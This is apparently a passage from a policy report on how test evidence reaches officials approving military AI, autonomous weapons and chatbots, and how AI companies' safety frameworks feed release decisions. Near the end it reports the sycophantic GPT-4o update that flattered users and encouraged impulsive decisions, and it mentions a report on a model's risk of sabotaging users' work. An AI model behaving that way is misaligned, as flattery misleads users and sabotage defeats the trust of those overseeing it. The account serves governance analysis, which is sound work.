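The same act added a duty that may have the opposite effect. In the text PolicyRisk prints, the director must now ensure that operational testing is "conducted in a manner that supports" the objectives of the defence acquisition system. This could mean only that testers should start early and avoid wasting a programme's time, which GAO has also wanted. But a programme manager could also quote it against a director who asked for another six months of trials. The law still describes the director as independent of the officials who buy weapons,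 so a determined director should be able to resist that argument, though one who wanted to please the Secretary would now have a legal reason to give way.

In June 2026, DOT&E was analysing its workload and staffing in response to questions from Congress. The Senate Armed Services Committee reported its 2027 authorisation bill on 15 June, two weeks before GAO published its review, but GAO had briefed the committees' staff in May.

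## How test evidence enters decisions to field military AI

Much of the AI that armed forces use never goes to DOT&E for review, because it is software bought outside the major weapon programmes the office oversees, but someone still has to approve it. American policy names the officials who must approve weapons that choose their own targets and lists what they must verify. It can be hard to find out who approved a chatbot on a classified network, or a program that suggests targets to an analyst, or which test results that person had seen.

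### The two reviews of an autonomous weapon

The American rules are in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09. The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Unless an exemption applies, three senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development, which starts at Milestone B for a major programme, and again before fielding.

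| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who must approve | The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | The under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment, and the Vice Chairman |
| Test evidence | Plans for tests under realistic conditions, including possible enemy action | Completed tests under those conditions, and proof that engineers can quickly reprogram the system |
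| Human control | A design that lets commanders and operators exercise appropriate judgment over the use of force | A demonstration that the controls, training and tactics allow this |
| Legal review | Preliminary | Complete |
| Monitoring | No separate requirement | A system for noticing changes in use, data or surroundings that could cause failures |

Any one of the three officials can stop the weapon by refusing to sign, a power DOT&E's director does not have. A working group supports their review, and DOT&E has a seat on it alongside lawyers, buyers, researchers and the Joint Staff. But if the weapon is not under DOT&E's oversight, the directive does not guarantee that the three officials will see what the testers themselves wrote.

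There is also no pass mark. The signatories must verify that tests have assessed the weapon's performance and reliability to a standard that fits the harm a mistaken attack could do. A weapon that failed 4 of 50 trials could satisfy that wording. Leaving the standard open makes sense, because an acceptable failure rate for a weapon that hunts submarines in mid-ocean would be far too high for one that hunts vehicles in a town. But it means that a great deal depends on how someone summarises the results for the three signatories, who are very busy.

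When DefenseScoop asked about reviews of lethal autonomous weapons, the Pentagon declined to discuss the process for any particular weapon (*After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*, 2023). Outsiders therefore can't check how the reviews have gone, including how often the officials who must sign off have refused.

The rules are also due to change. In June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and required yearly reviews after that. The update was still pending in late July, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

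### Systems that the review does not cover

A weapon needs no senior review if it attacks only targets that an operator has selected. Weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming objects such as missiles and drones are also exempt, provided a person supervises them and can step in. The exemption for defensive weapons is sensible because a crew may have only seconds to react and the target is usually a machine, but it still carries risk. In 2003, American Patriot batteries, which defend against missiles and hostile aircraft, shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen.

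The directive also leaves out cyber capabilities, unarmed vehicles and autonomous systems that are not weapons. Software that recommends a target to an officer may therefore escape the review even if the officer accepts nearly every recommendation. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes closing this gap by treating the whole chain of software between finding a target and striking it as a weapon system.

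The armed service that wants a weapon initially decides whether it needs the review. The service can ask the working group for advice, but only the service submits the request for review. A similar judgment arises when engineers update an approved weapon, which needs a new review if its algorithms, targets or surroundings differ "substantially" from those the signatories approved. When software changes every few weeks, many small updates could add up to a substantial difference even if no single update is substantial.

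The requirement to test covers more weapons than the requirement to seek approval. All autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must go through realistic trials, however they were bought and whether or not DOT&E oversees them. But the services run these trials themselves, and DOT&E approves the test plans only for major programmes and others it selects. For the rest, a service can satisfy the directive with a plan that nobody outside the service has examined.

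The Pentagon often buys AI software outside its "major" programmes. A programme counts as major mainly because of its cost, and many software projects cost too little to qualify. In December 2019 Congress created a separate route for buying software and provided that projects on it would not normally count as major programmes, whatever they cost. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made it the default route for software in March 2025. The Pentagon also buys prototypes through flexible agreements outside ordinary procurement law, and it can buy access to a commercial model.

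The legal limit on production before the operational test suits software badly. It is meant for weapons that the Pentagon builds in small numbers, tests and then builds in large numbers, whereas a developer can copy a program to every headquarters within hours.

### Waivers and the pressure for speed

In cases of urgent military need, Directive 3000.09 allows the officials who conduct its two senior reviews to ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive those reviews. The waiver provision does not cover the directive's separate section on testing, so on paper an urgently needed weapon must still be tested.

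The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 treats testing and certification rules, along with rules on data sharing and contracts, as possible obstacles to fielding. It sets up a board that can waive requirements that are not in statute. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) quotes Hegseth's call for an "AI-first" force.

This leaves testing in place but makes the difference between law and policy much more important. The board cannot waive the statute that requires a major weapon to complete its operational test. Directive 3000.09 is only a policy, so the board could apparently waive parts of it. However, the directive has its own waiver procedure, and it is unclear which would prevail.

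A bill before the Senate would put several of the directive's testing rules into law. It would also require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons and share details of its AI safety testing with Congress, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The committee behind the bill largely endorsed autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of them, according to Liang (2026) in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

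A memo that Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026 shows how pressure for speed can alter decisions about defences against drones. Safety and legal reviews are the main checks on many of these defences, because they fall under the exemption for supervised defensive weapons. The memo requires officials to treat delay as a risk in itself. Officials who refuse a request must sign an explanation and send it to a central task force, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. If officials do not answer a request within 30 days, the requester notifies the Secretary's office.

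The memo's approach has considerable merit. A base with hostile drones overhead is in danger while it waits for paperwork, and the memo requires every obstacle to have an owner and a deadline, which the vibration reports on Ajax lacked. But the published accounts mention no matching duty to explain an approval. An official with thin evidence that a system is dangerous will find it much easier to approve the system than to refuse it, and most evidence of danger is thin at first. The memo does require testing to indicate "low or manageable risk" before an interim approval, so the rigor of the test still matters a good deal.

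The organization that deploys autonomous weapons may also end up testing them. Two days later Hegseth launched Project Agincourt, a plan for a new military command for autonomous weapons. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* predicts that one joint task force will handle operational testing, training and deployment. The armed services already run their own operational tests, but through test commands separate from the fighting units. A task force ordered to deploy quickly would have a stake in the results of its own tests.

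### An adviser with three staff

Under Directive 3000.09, the Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) advises the Secretary on AI in weapons, issues guidance on testing it, and helps turn the Pentagon's ethical principles into testable requirements. The Pentagon has since made the office report to the under secretary for research and engineering, one of the three officials who approve a weapon's development, so it is now one step further from the Secretary.

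GAO reported in October 2026 that the Pentagon's Responsible AI Division had filled only three of its ten posts by February. Officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a reorganisation. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Military Times, 2026) reports that a council through which the armed services exchanged information on responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and that 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's plan for responsible AI were unfinished.

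GAO also questioned officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, which included tools for identifying targets and processing surveillance. Six said their teams had identified risks in operational use. Four said their requirements were not in line with the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously once it was in use. Some of the projects were at an early stage, when not knowing this is understandable, and ten projects are too few to represent the rest. But signatories must verify a monitoring system, among other things, before fielding an autonomous weapon, and it is hard to add one late. Alissa Czyz, who directed GAO's review, told KJZZ that the principles come from a memo and are not binding instructions.

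### Britain's policy and the lawyers' evidence

Britain has no equivalent of the three named signatories. Its policy, Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936) of November 2024, covers all military AI, from office software to weapons. Each main part of the defence organisation appoints a senior officer for responsible AI, and project teams assess ethical risks throughout a system's life and refer the more serious ones upwards. The Cove, an Australian Army website, summarises the British standard for weapons as "appropriate human oversight", whereas the standard in the American directive is appropriate levels of human judgment.

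JSP 936 covers many systems that Directive 3000.09 leaves out, including advisory software, but it relies heavily on the ordinary reporting line. A project team has to recognise a risk, rate it as serious and send it up. On the Ajax programme, capable people were reluctant to do that while a problem was still unproven.

British weapons must also pass a legal review. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Britain is a party to the protocol. The United States is not, but it reviews its weapons under its own policy, and Directive 3000.09 requires the legal review to be completed before fielding.

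A lawyer reviewing a rifle can answer most of the questions from its design. If a weapon uses software to recognise targets, the lawyer also needs test data to judge whether soldiers can aim it at a military target and not at civilians. Suppose such a weapon makes 20 errors in 1,000 trials, an error rate of 2 per cent. If 2 of those errors came from 900 trials in open desert and 18 came from 100 trials in a town, the error rate is about 0.2 per cent in the desert and 18 per cent in the town. A lawyer who has only the overall figure might approve the weapon for both settings, but one who has the breakdown could approve it for the desert and forbid its use in towns.

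Article 36 does not specify what data the lawyers must receive, who supplies it or whether anyone outside government may read the review. In practice, the programme seeking the weapon usually holds the test results. Lawyers also disagree about whether the article covers software that only gives advice. A review can also come too early for test results to exist, because a state must begin it while the weapon is still a design. The United States solves this timing problem by conducting a preliminary review and then a complete one, as long as the lawyers doing the second review receive the later data.

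Hegseth's counter-drone memo puts some pressure on lawyers not to ask for more test evidence. Legal reviews of those weapons should generally take no more than 10 days, counted from when the lawyers have the necessary information, according to the Pentagon announcement carried by The St Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. That condition protects the review if the lawyers decide what information is necessary. But a lawyer who asks on day nine for test results broken down by terrain will be responsible for a delay, which the memo treats as a danger.

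### Grok on classified networks

None of these procedures was designed for a general chatbot. In February 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed an agreement allowing the military to use its chatbot Grok in classified systems, a Defense official confirmed to Axios (*Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems*, 2026). Staff in several parts of the federal government had already examined Grok and found problems, according to The Wall Street Journal (*Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot*, 2026).

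According to the newspaper, the National Security Agency (NSA), a Defense Department agency that helps protect the department's classified networks, reviewed several language models in November 2024. It found security concerns with Grok that it did not find with others, including Anthropic's Claude. The findings discouraged some parts of the Pentagon from using Grok. CDAO also declined to pursue Grok during the Biden administration, partly because the sources of its training data were hard to trace and partly because xAI had done too little to find weaknesses by attacking its own model.

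In July 2025, CDAO awarded xAI a contract worth up to $200 million, alongside similar ones for Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. In September, the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the whole government, approved xAI's Grok for every agency (Axios, *Trump admin to use Elon Musk's Grok chatbot for government business*, 2025).

A team inside GSA then circulated a critical report to the agency's leaders. The team wrote that Grok's failures went beyond unusual cases and reflected "a broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations", meaning that without added safeguards it was too ready to do what users asked. Largely for safety reasons, GSA kept Grok off a website where federal employees try out different models, although officials had orders to put xAI's logo on the site.

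The concerns reached Ed Forst, the head of GSA, according to Futurism. Forst took them to the White House, and the President's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, called xAI. The company replied that it had a separate platform for government and was working on safety fixes. This account of that last exchange comes from a Particle.news summary of press reports, *Pentagon Clears Musk’s Grok for Classified Use Despite Safety Warnings*, and needs more caution than the rest.

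The Pentagon's Responsible AI Division had sent memos on Grok's safety up its chain of command. Its chief, Matthew Johnson, left in mid-February, in part because he thought safety had become an afterthought, according to people who spoke to the Journal. Johnson referred the newspaper to a post in which he praised his team and described "impossible situations".

The public evidence for each part of this story varies a good deal.

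| Event | What supports it |
|---|---|
| GSA's approval of Grok for all agencies | A public announcement, with named officials |
| The agreement on classified use | An unnamed Defense official; the text is not public |
| GSA's critical report | A sentence the Journal quoted from it; otherwise unnamed people |
| The NSA review | Unnamed people; the review is classified |
| The Responsible AI memos | Unnamed people; Johnson confirmed only that he had left |
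| The warning to the White House | Press accounts of what officials said privately |

Government officials who replied on the record did not dispute that the assessments existed. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, told the Journal that the department was excited to have xAI on board and looked forward to putting Grok on its AI platform. Josh Gruenbaum, who runs purchasing at GSA, said the agency had evaluated Grok rigorously, followed its procedures and decided to keep it "on schedule", which probably refers to GSA's catalogue of approved suppliers. Musk and xAI did not respond to the Journal, and xAI did not respond to Axios.

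Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Hegseth on 15 March with ten questions and requests, and set a deadline of 30 March (Warren, 2026). She asked for the agreement, a summary of the concerns raised by NSA, GSA and Johnson, and an explanation of what the Pentagon had done about them. She also asked whether the department had tested and evaluated Grok, as it would in other purchases. If Hegseth answered, neither he nor Warren appears to have made the answers public.

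Warren took her letter's account of the agency reviews from the Journal, so the letter is not a second source for them. Some of her other concerns apply poorly to a classified network. She cited hundreds of thousands of Grok conversations that had turned up on Google, but they came from the public version, and a classified network has no connection to the open internet. Her concern about "data poisoning", in which somebody corrupts the data a model learns from, applies much better because the damage would be in the model before it reached the network.

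Nobody has said publicly who approved the agreement, so it is impossible to say firmly whether that person lacked the findings or overruled them. One reason to think the person lacked them is that no rule appears to have required anyone to bring them together. GSA was evaluating Grok for civilian agencies, and the Pentagon did not have to respond to its report. Some Pentagon offices knew about the NSA review, and each seems to have decided for itself how to interpret it. The memos went up a chain of command, but no account shows how far they got. Lawfare noted that federal guidance directs agencies to reassess AI that presents serious risks rather than rely on earlier approvals. The White House memorandum of June 2026 describes part of that guidance as covering systems outside national security, and orders a separate policy for national security systems.

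The case that officials overruled the warnings is stronger. Political Wire's *Agencies Raise Alarms About Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot* (2026) quotes the Journal's opening lines, which say the warnings came before the agreement. One of the reviews came from an agency within the Defense Department, and another had reached the White House. It would be surprising if none of this had reached the people negotiating with xAI. The warnings were publicly reported on 27 February, so going ahead with Grok after that date meant doing so despite the findings.

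The Pentagon had reasons to use xAI's Grok. Claude was the only model in the military's classified systems, and the Pentagon was in a dispute with Anthropic, which refused to allow Claude's use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. xAI had accepted a standard of "all lawful use", and officials had found Grok good at playing an adversary in war games. The findings against Grok also had limits. The NSA review was 15 months old, and xAI had since released new generations of the model. GSA's criticism concerned Grok without added safeguards, which the Pentagon might add.

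A decision-maker could have recorded all this in a risk acceptance. The Pentagon may have such a record, but it has not published or mentioned one, so neither Congress nor the agencies that raised the warnings can tell whether anyone answered them.

### A memo from the official who could refuse

The Army had a much shorter reporting line when it examined Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2). This software combines a division's maps, messages, and information on supplies and targets in one system, and uses AI to help commanders. The defence company Anduril was building the prototype with Palantir, Microsoft and others. In September 2025 the Army's chief technology officer, Gabriele Chiulli, wrote in a memo that the Army should treat the prototype as "very high risk".

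Reuters reported on the memo that October. The Army could not control who saw what in the system, see what users were doing or verify that the software was secure. Any authorised user might reach data beyond their clearance, and an enemy who got in might remain undetected. One application had 25 serious flaws in its code, and three others each had more than 200 flaws still to be assessed.

Chiulli was responsible for authorising the system to run on Army networks, so the finding reached the decision-maker without an intermediary and kept its blunt wording. The Army's chief information officer, Leonel Garciga, said afterwards that the memo was part of a process that had helped to sort out and reduce the weaknesses. Anduril called the memo an outdated snapshot, and Palantir said that nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform.

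This was probably a success. The Army found the faults in a prototype, when they were cheap to fix, and software engineers can repair access controls far faster than General Dynamics could redesign a vehicle. But the memo became public only because somebody leaked it, and the Army and its contractors then had a strong incentive to say the faults were fixed. They said so without publishing an independent retest.

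### What a 90 per cent accuracy figure leaves out

In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 and the Hebrew site Local Call reported that the Israeli military had used a system called Lavender, which at its peak had marked as many as 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. The report, by Yuval Abraham, relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said that about two weeks into the war, staff had checked a random sample of several hundred of the system's selections by hand and found it about 90 per cent accurate in identifying people linked to Hamas, and that the military then approved its wide use.

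The Israeli military denied this account. It said that it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one, that Lavender was a database for cross-checking intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. The two versions are hard to reconcile, and outsiders have not been able to inspect the system. If the officers' account is right, a test took place and its result reached the people deciding, but it gave them little information.

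If 10 per cent of selections are wrong, the system misidentifies 100 of every 1,000 people it flags, or 3,700 of 37,000. An error rate estimated from a sample is also uncertain. If staff checked 300 selections and found 30 wrong, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the error rate would run from about 7 to 14 per cent, or roughly 70 to 140 people in every 1,000.

The meaning of "90 per cent accurate" also depends on who was counted. The officers described a check of people whom the system had already flagged. The same phrase could describe a far worse system, one that classifies 90 per cent of everyone correctly. In a city of a million adults, of whom 20,000 are fighters, a system that is right about 90 per cent of the fighters and 90 per cent of the civilians would flag 18,000 fighters and 98,000 civilians. About 84 per cent of the people on its list would be civilians. A commander who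 saw only the 90 per cent figure could not tell which kind of system it described.

Even a correct error rate may no longer apply once users change the system's settings. Such a system gives each person a score, and somebody chooses the cutoff above which a person goes on the list. Suppose that 900 of the 1,000 people with the highest scores are fighters, so the error rate is 10 per cent. Commanders who want more targets then lower the cutoff and add another 1,000 people, of whom 600 are fighters. Now 500 of the 2,000 names are wrong, and the error rate is 25 per cent, although the software is the same and the original check was sound. Abraham's sources said that the cutoff did change, and that lowering it added people such as police officers and civil defence workers.

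The figure also doesn't count anyone who was near the target, because the check covered only whether a name belonged on the list. The officers said that the military often struck people at home, and that in the early weeks it accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. A link to Hamas also doesn't settle whether a particular person was a lawful target, which a legal reviewer would have had to decide.

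A careful human check of each name could have removed many of the errors. The officers said they often spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. This check would catch a woman the system had flagged by mistake, but not a man flagged because of his name or because his phone had once belonged to a militant.

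## How AI companies bring evaluation results into release decisions

Developers decide to release a general AI model before the Pentagon or any other customer can buy it. Most large developers publish a framework that explains how test results should inform that decision. These frameworks began as voluntary promises. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires large developers to publish one and follow it, but the companies still write the rules, including who decides on a release.

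The three most detailed frameworks come from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. At OpenAI, a panel of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reviews test results and makes recommendations. Anthropic has an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer and a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and can elect most of its directors. Google DeepMind relies on internal councils.

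| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the summary | Staff; the framework names no team | Staff, in a Risk Report on all deployed models | A test group outside the model's development team reports to a council |
| Who decides | The chief executive or someone the chief executive designates | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, under the 2025 rules | An internal governance body |
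| Whether the board can reverse the decision | Yes, explicitly | The board and the Trust must approve certain Risk Reports | The framework gives the parent company's board no role |
| If evaluators disagree | The group's chair settles its position; staff can report breaches of the policy | Staff can report breaches, or ask informally whether something is one | The framework sets out no procedure |

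### From test to launch at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three dangerous abilities: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research itself. Each has two thresholds. A model at the High level significantly increases an existing danger, and one at the Critical level creates a new kind of danger. A release goes through these steps:

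1. Staff run automated tests and put the results in a Capabilities Report, with anything that affects how to interpret them.
2. The Safety Advisory Group decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. It can first ask for a "deep dive", such as trials with human experts or tests by outsiders.
3. If the model has crossed one, staff write a Safeguards Report on how severe harm could happen, how well the protections work and what risk remains.
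4. The group recommends release, asks for more evidence, or finds the safeguards inadequate and proposes others.
5. The chief executive or a designated deputy makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk.
6. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision and demand reports, and the board can reverse it.

Like the Pentagon's test office, the advisory group advises but does not decide, and it has much less protection. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, appoints its members and chair for one-year terms and can make decisions, including whether to launch a model, without the group's recommendation. Under the framework, the group cannot "filibuster". The Pentagon, by contrast, must wait for the test director's report before starting full production. *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* reports that OpenAI did not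 name the group's members when the framework came out.

It is also unclear who now writes the reports. In the trial version of the framework, OpenAI gave that job to a Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks. The 2025 version names no team. In August 2026 OpenAI dissolved the Preparedness team and gave its duties to other groups, according to OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), a machine-written summary of press reports. Little may have changed if another safety team took over the reports, but if the people building a model now summarise its risks, the advisory group is relying on people with a much larger stake in the outcome.

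OpenAI has committed to recording the group's decision and its reasons, and employees can ask for a summary. But if members disagree, the chair decides, and nothing requires the minority's view to go to the chief executive with the recommendation. Any employee can report a breach of the policy, but that does not help an evaluator who thinks the group followed the policy and still misjudged the risk. NASA's formal dissent process covers that kind of disagreement.

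The board committee is better placed than most to resist commercial pressure. Its chair is Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, is no longer a member. The OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano, who worked at the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has joined the committee. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, points out that OpenAI's restructuring agreements with two state attorneys general require directors to consider only the company's mission in safety decisions and ignore shareholders' financial interests. This requirement addresses the directors' motives more than the information they receive. The committee can ask for any report, but the framework does not require it to see the advisory group's recommendation before a launch.

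A second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, adds something close to a risk acceptance. OpenAI must write down why the remaining risk is acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would undermine that judgment, but it does not have to name the person who accepted the risk. The document also covers much smaller disasters, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident, whereas the Preparedness Framework starts at thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars.

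OpenAI began rewriting the Preparedness Framework in August 2026. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described a safety review that a model must pass to reach each new stage. The determinations from that review "may be reviewed" with the advisory group. Under the 2025 rules, the advisory group's review was a standard part of every covered release. The new wording may only be a loose summary, but if it is the new rule, the group's review is no longer guaranteed.

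### Anthropic's risk reports

Under Anthropic's rules in 2025, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether to release a model that might have crossed a threshold. Before releasing such a model, they had to share their decision and the evidence with the board and the Trust. OpenAI's framework has no such step.

The officer was an insider. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, took over the post in 2024 from Sam McCandlish, the chief technology officer, according to *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*. Both men were co-founders. The Columbia investigators criticised NASA for a similar overlap of roles. But the overlap has some advantages, because a co-founder can refuse a launch with far less fear for his job than a mid-level safety manager can.

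Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, introduced Risk Reports that estimate the combined risk from all of the company's deployed models. This partly addresses the problem at NASA, where nobody was responsible for adding up the accepted hazards. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, the reports also explain why the company is continuing, and they let it state that the risk from the whole industry is unacceptably high but that it will proceed anyway. Developers rarely tell outsiders that they understood a finding and went ahead despite it.

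The board and the Trust must approve a Risk Report if the decision to proceed depends partly on marginal risk, meaning the danger a model adds to what other companies' models already pose. The extra approval makes sense because arguments from marginal risk can be correct for each company but badly misleading for all of them together. Suppose five companies each have a model that could help a terrorist equally well, and the terrorist needs only one. Each company can truthfully report that its release adds almost no risk, although the risk would not exist if all five held back. OpenAI's framework also lets it relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first be satisfied that this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and stay more protective than the rival.

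Anthropic (2026) has since given the Trust more control over who checks the reports. The Trust can request an outside review, approves Anthropic's choice of reviewers and receives regular briefings. Under version 3.0, outside review was compulsory only for a "highly capable" model whose report Anthropic had significantly redacted, and GovAI considers "highly capable" a very high bar. Another update made clear that Anthropic remains free to pause development whenever it chooses, even if the policy does not require it, but evaluators cannot make it pause.

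An evaluation finding can understate a model's abilities before anyone summarises it. Anthropic reported in its review of the policy's first year that some tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as making several attempts and keeping the best one. If a model completes a dangerous task in 10 per cent of single attempts, it has a 65 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts (1 − 0.9^10). A report based on single attempts could therefore make the model look much safer than it would be if an attacker kept trying. Anthropic had disclosed the gap in its internal report, so the people deciding knew about it, and the company judged the added risk to be low.

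In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out had become harder and more subjective than it would like. It still published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its users' work, the kind of report it would have needed to produce if the model had crossed the threshold. This was a good way to handle an uncertain finding, because the extra scrutiny no longer depended on settling whether the model had crossed the threshold.

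### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses early-warning tests. Each dangerous ability has an alert threshold below the level that would cause real concern, and a model that reaches this threshold triggers a response plan. If a model reaches the dangerous level, the framework prohibits general release until a governance body has accepted a safety case. An earlier version named three internal councils that might approve response plans, two at DeepMind and one at Google, so outsiders generally cannot tell who approved a particular model.

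Google's "assurance" testing is stronger than its equivalent at many companies. According to Google's technical reports on its Gemini models, a group outside the development team runs these tests for the people reviewing a release. The group shares its broad findings with the developers but keeps the questions secret, so that the developers cannot train the model to pass. In 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for helping with cyberattacks. Google prepared a response plan and kept the model in use, which its framework allows because the alert is only a warning.

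Meta and xAI publish less about the people involved. Under Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, an unnamed leadership team reads the risk assessment and then approves the model, asks for more tests or requires more safeguards. The Risk Management Framework that xAI published in August 2025 gives little detail about who makes the final decision, but it sets a numerical pass mark, which the other companies mostly avoid. xAI will deploy a system if it lies less than half the time on one test of honesty. A numerical threshold makes it harder for anyone to obscure a result before it reaches the decision-makers, though this one would allow the release of a model that lied in 49 per cent of the test cases.

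### A skipped approval and a disputed edit

Microsoft and OpenAI once had a joint Deployment Safety Board with more power on paper than OpenAI's advisory group. OpenAI's most capable models needed the board's approval before release. In late 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of what became GPT-4 on Bing users in India without asking the board first. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the episode to The New York Times in June 2024. Microsoft denied it, then confirmed that Bing had run small tests that the board had not reviewed beforehand but approved later.

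OpenAI's independent directors found out when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a board meeting, Keach Hagey reported in The Wall Street Journal in 2025. Hagey also reported that Altman had told directors the joint board had approved three contested additions to GPT-4. When director Helen Toner asked for the paperwork, she found approval for only one.

The joint board had no chance to use its veto in India because nobody submitted the test for approval. Microsoft may not have considered a small trial a release. OpenAI's current framework makes that reading less plausible because it covers significant changes to existing models and major systems that only its own staff will use. It also has the advisory group decide doubtful cases, though someone still has to refer them to the group.

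Google launched its Bard chatbot in March 2023. In April, Bloomberg reported that Jen Gennai, who led Google's AI governance work, had overruled a risk evaluation in which members of her team said Bard was not ready because it could cause harm. The New York Times had reported earlier that month that she changed the document, removing the reviewers' recommendation against launching and playing down the risks. Both reports relied on unnamed sources.

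Gennai disputed this. She told The Times that reviewers were not supposed to say whether an experimental product should go ahead, and that she had corrected wrong assumptions and added more risks. She told Bloomberg that she had sent the resulting analysis to senior leaders, who approved a limited launch with extra safeguards. If the newspapers' sources are right, the decision-makers received a weakened version of the finding. If Gennai is right, they received a fuller list of risks than the reviewers had written, but apparently not the reviewers' view that Google should wait. Sending the original evaluation along with her edited version would have avoided most of the dispute.

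### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented release decision inside an AI company concerns an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI began releasing it on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about a day.

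OpenAI explained the decision a week after the release in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial in separate tests. One was a new training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people often approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI thought the changes together had weakened the main signal that had limited flattery.

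Before the launch, OpenAI had three kinds of evidence about the model's behaviour. Results on its standard tests generally looked good, but none of the tests used for release decisions measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, which gives some users the old model and others the new one, the small sample of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Expert testers on the staff had also spent time talking to the model, in what OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". Some said it felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not identify the problem as sycophancy.

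OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update because of these impressions, even though the measured results were positive. It released the update, mainly because users had liked the model, and later called this "the wrong call".

The decision-makers received the finding but gave it too little weight. The A/B test could not show that the model wasn't sycophantic, because people also like a model that flatters them. The decision-makers' mistake is understandable, since a number from real users seems more solid than a feeling.

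An example with invented numbers shows how little the good A/B result should have reassured them. Suppose 10 per cent of updates are harmfully sycophantic. In A/B tests, users prefer 80 per cent of the sound updates and 90 per cent of the sycophantic ones, while expert testers feel uneasy about 20 per cent of the sound ones and 70 per cent of the sycophantic ones. A good A/B result alone raises the chance that an update is sycophantic from 10 to 11 per cent. If the testers are also uneasy, the chance is 30 per cent, assuming the two kinds of evidence are independent for a given type of update. The good A/B result does nothing to offset the testers' warning, because sycophantic updates are more likely than sound ones to get it.

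OpenAI had a reason not to stop a launch every time testers had such a feeling. With these numbers, testers would object to a quarter of all updates, and 72 per cent of their objections would be false alarms. At that rate, a sensible response is to delay the launch for a few days and build a test for whatever is bothering them, rather than release the update to ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users to find out whether the testers were right.

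OpenAI's Preparedness Framework would probably not have caught the problem, because it covers only the most severe harms. The current version, published nine days before the release began, also removed persuasion from the list of tracked risks and left it to other policies. The Safety Advisory Group had no obvious reason to examine an update that made ChatGPT more flattering but not much more capable.

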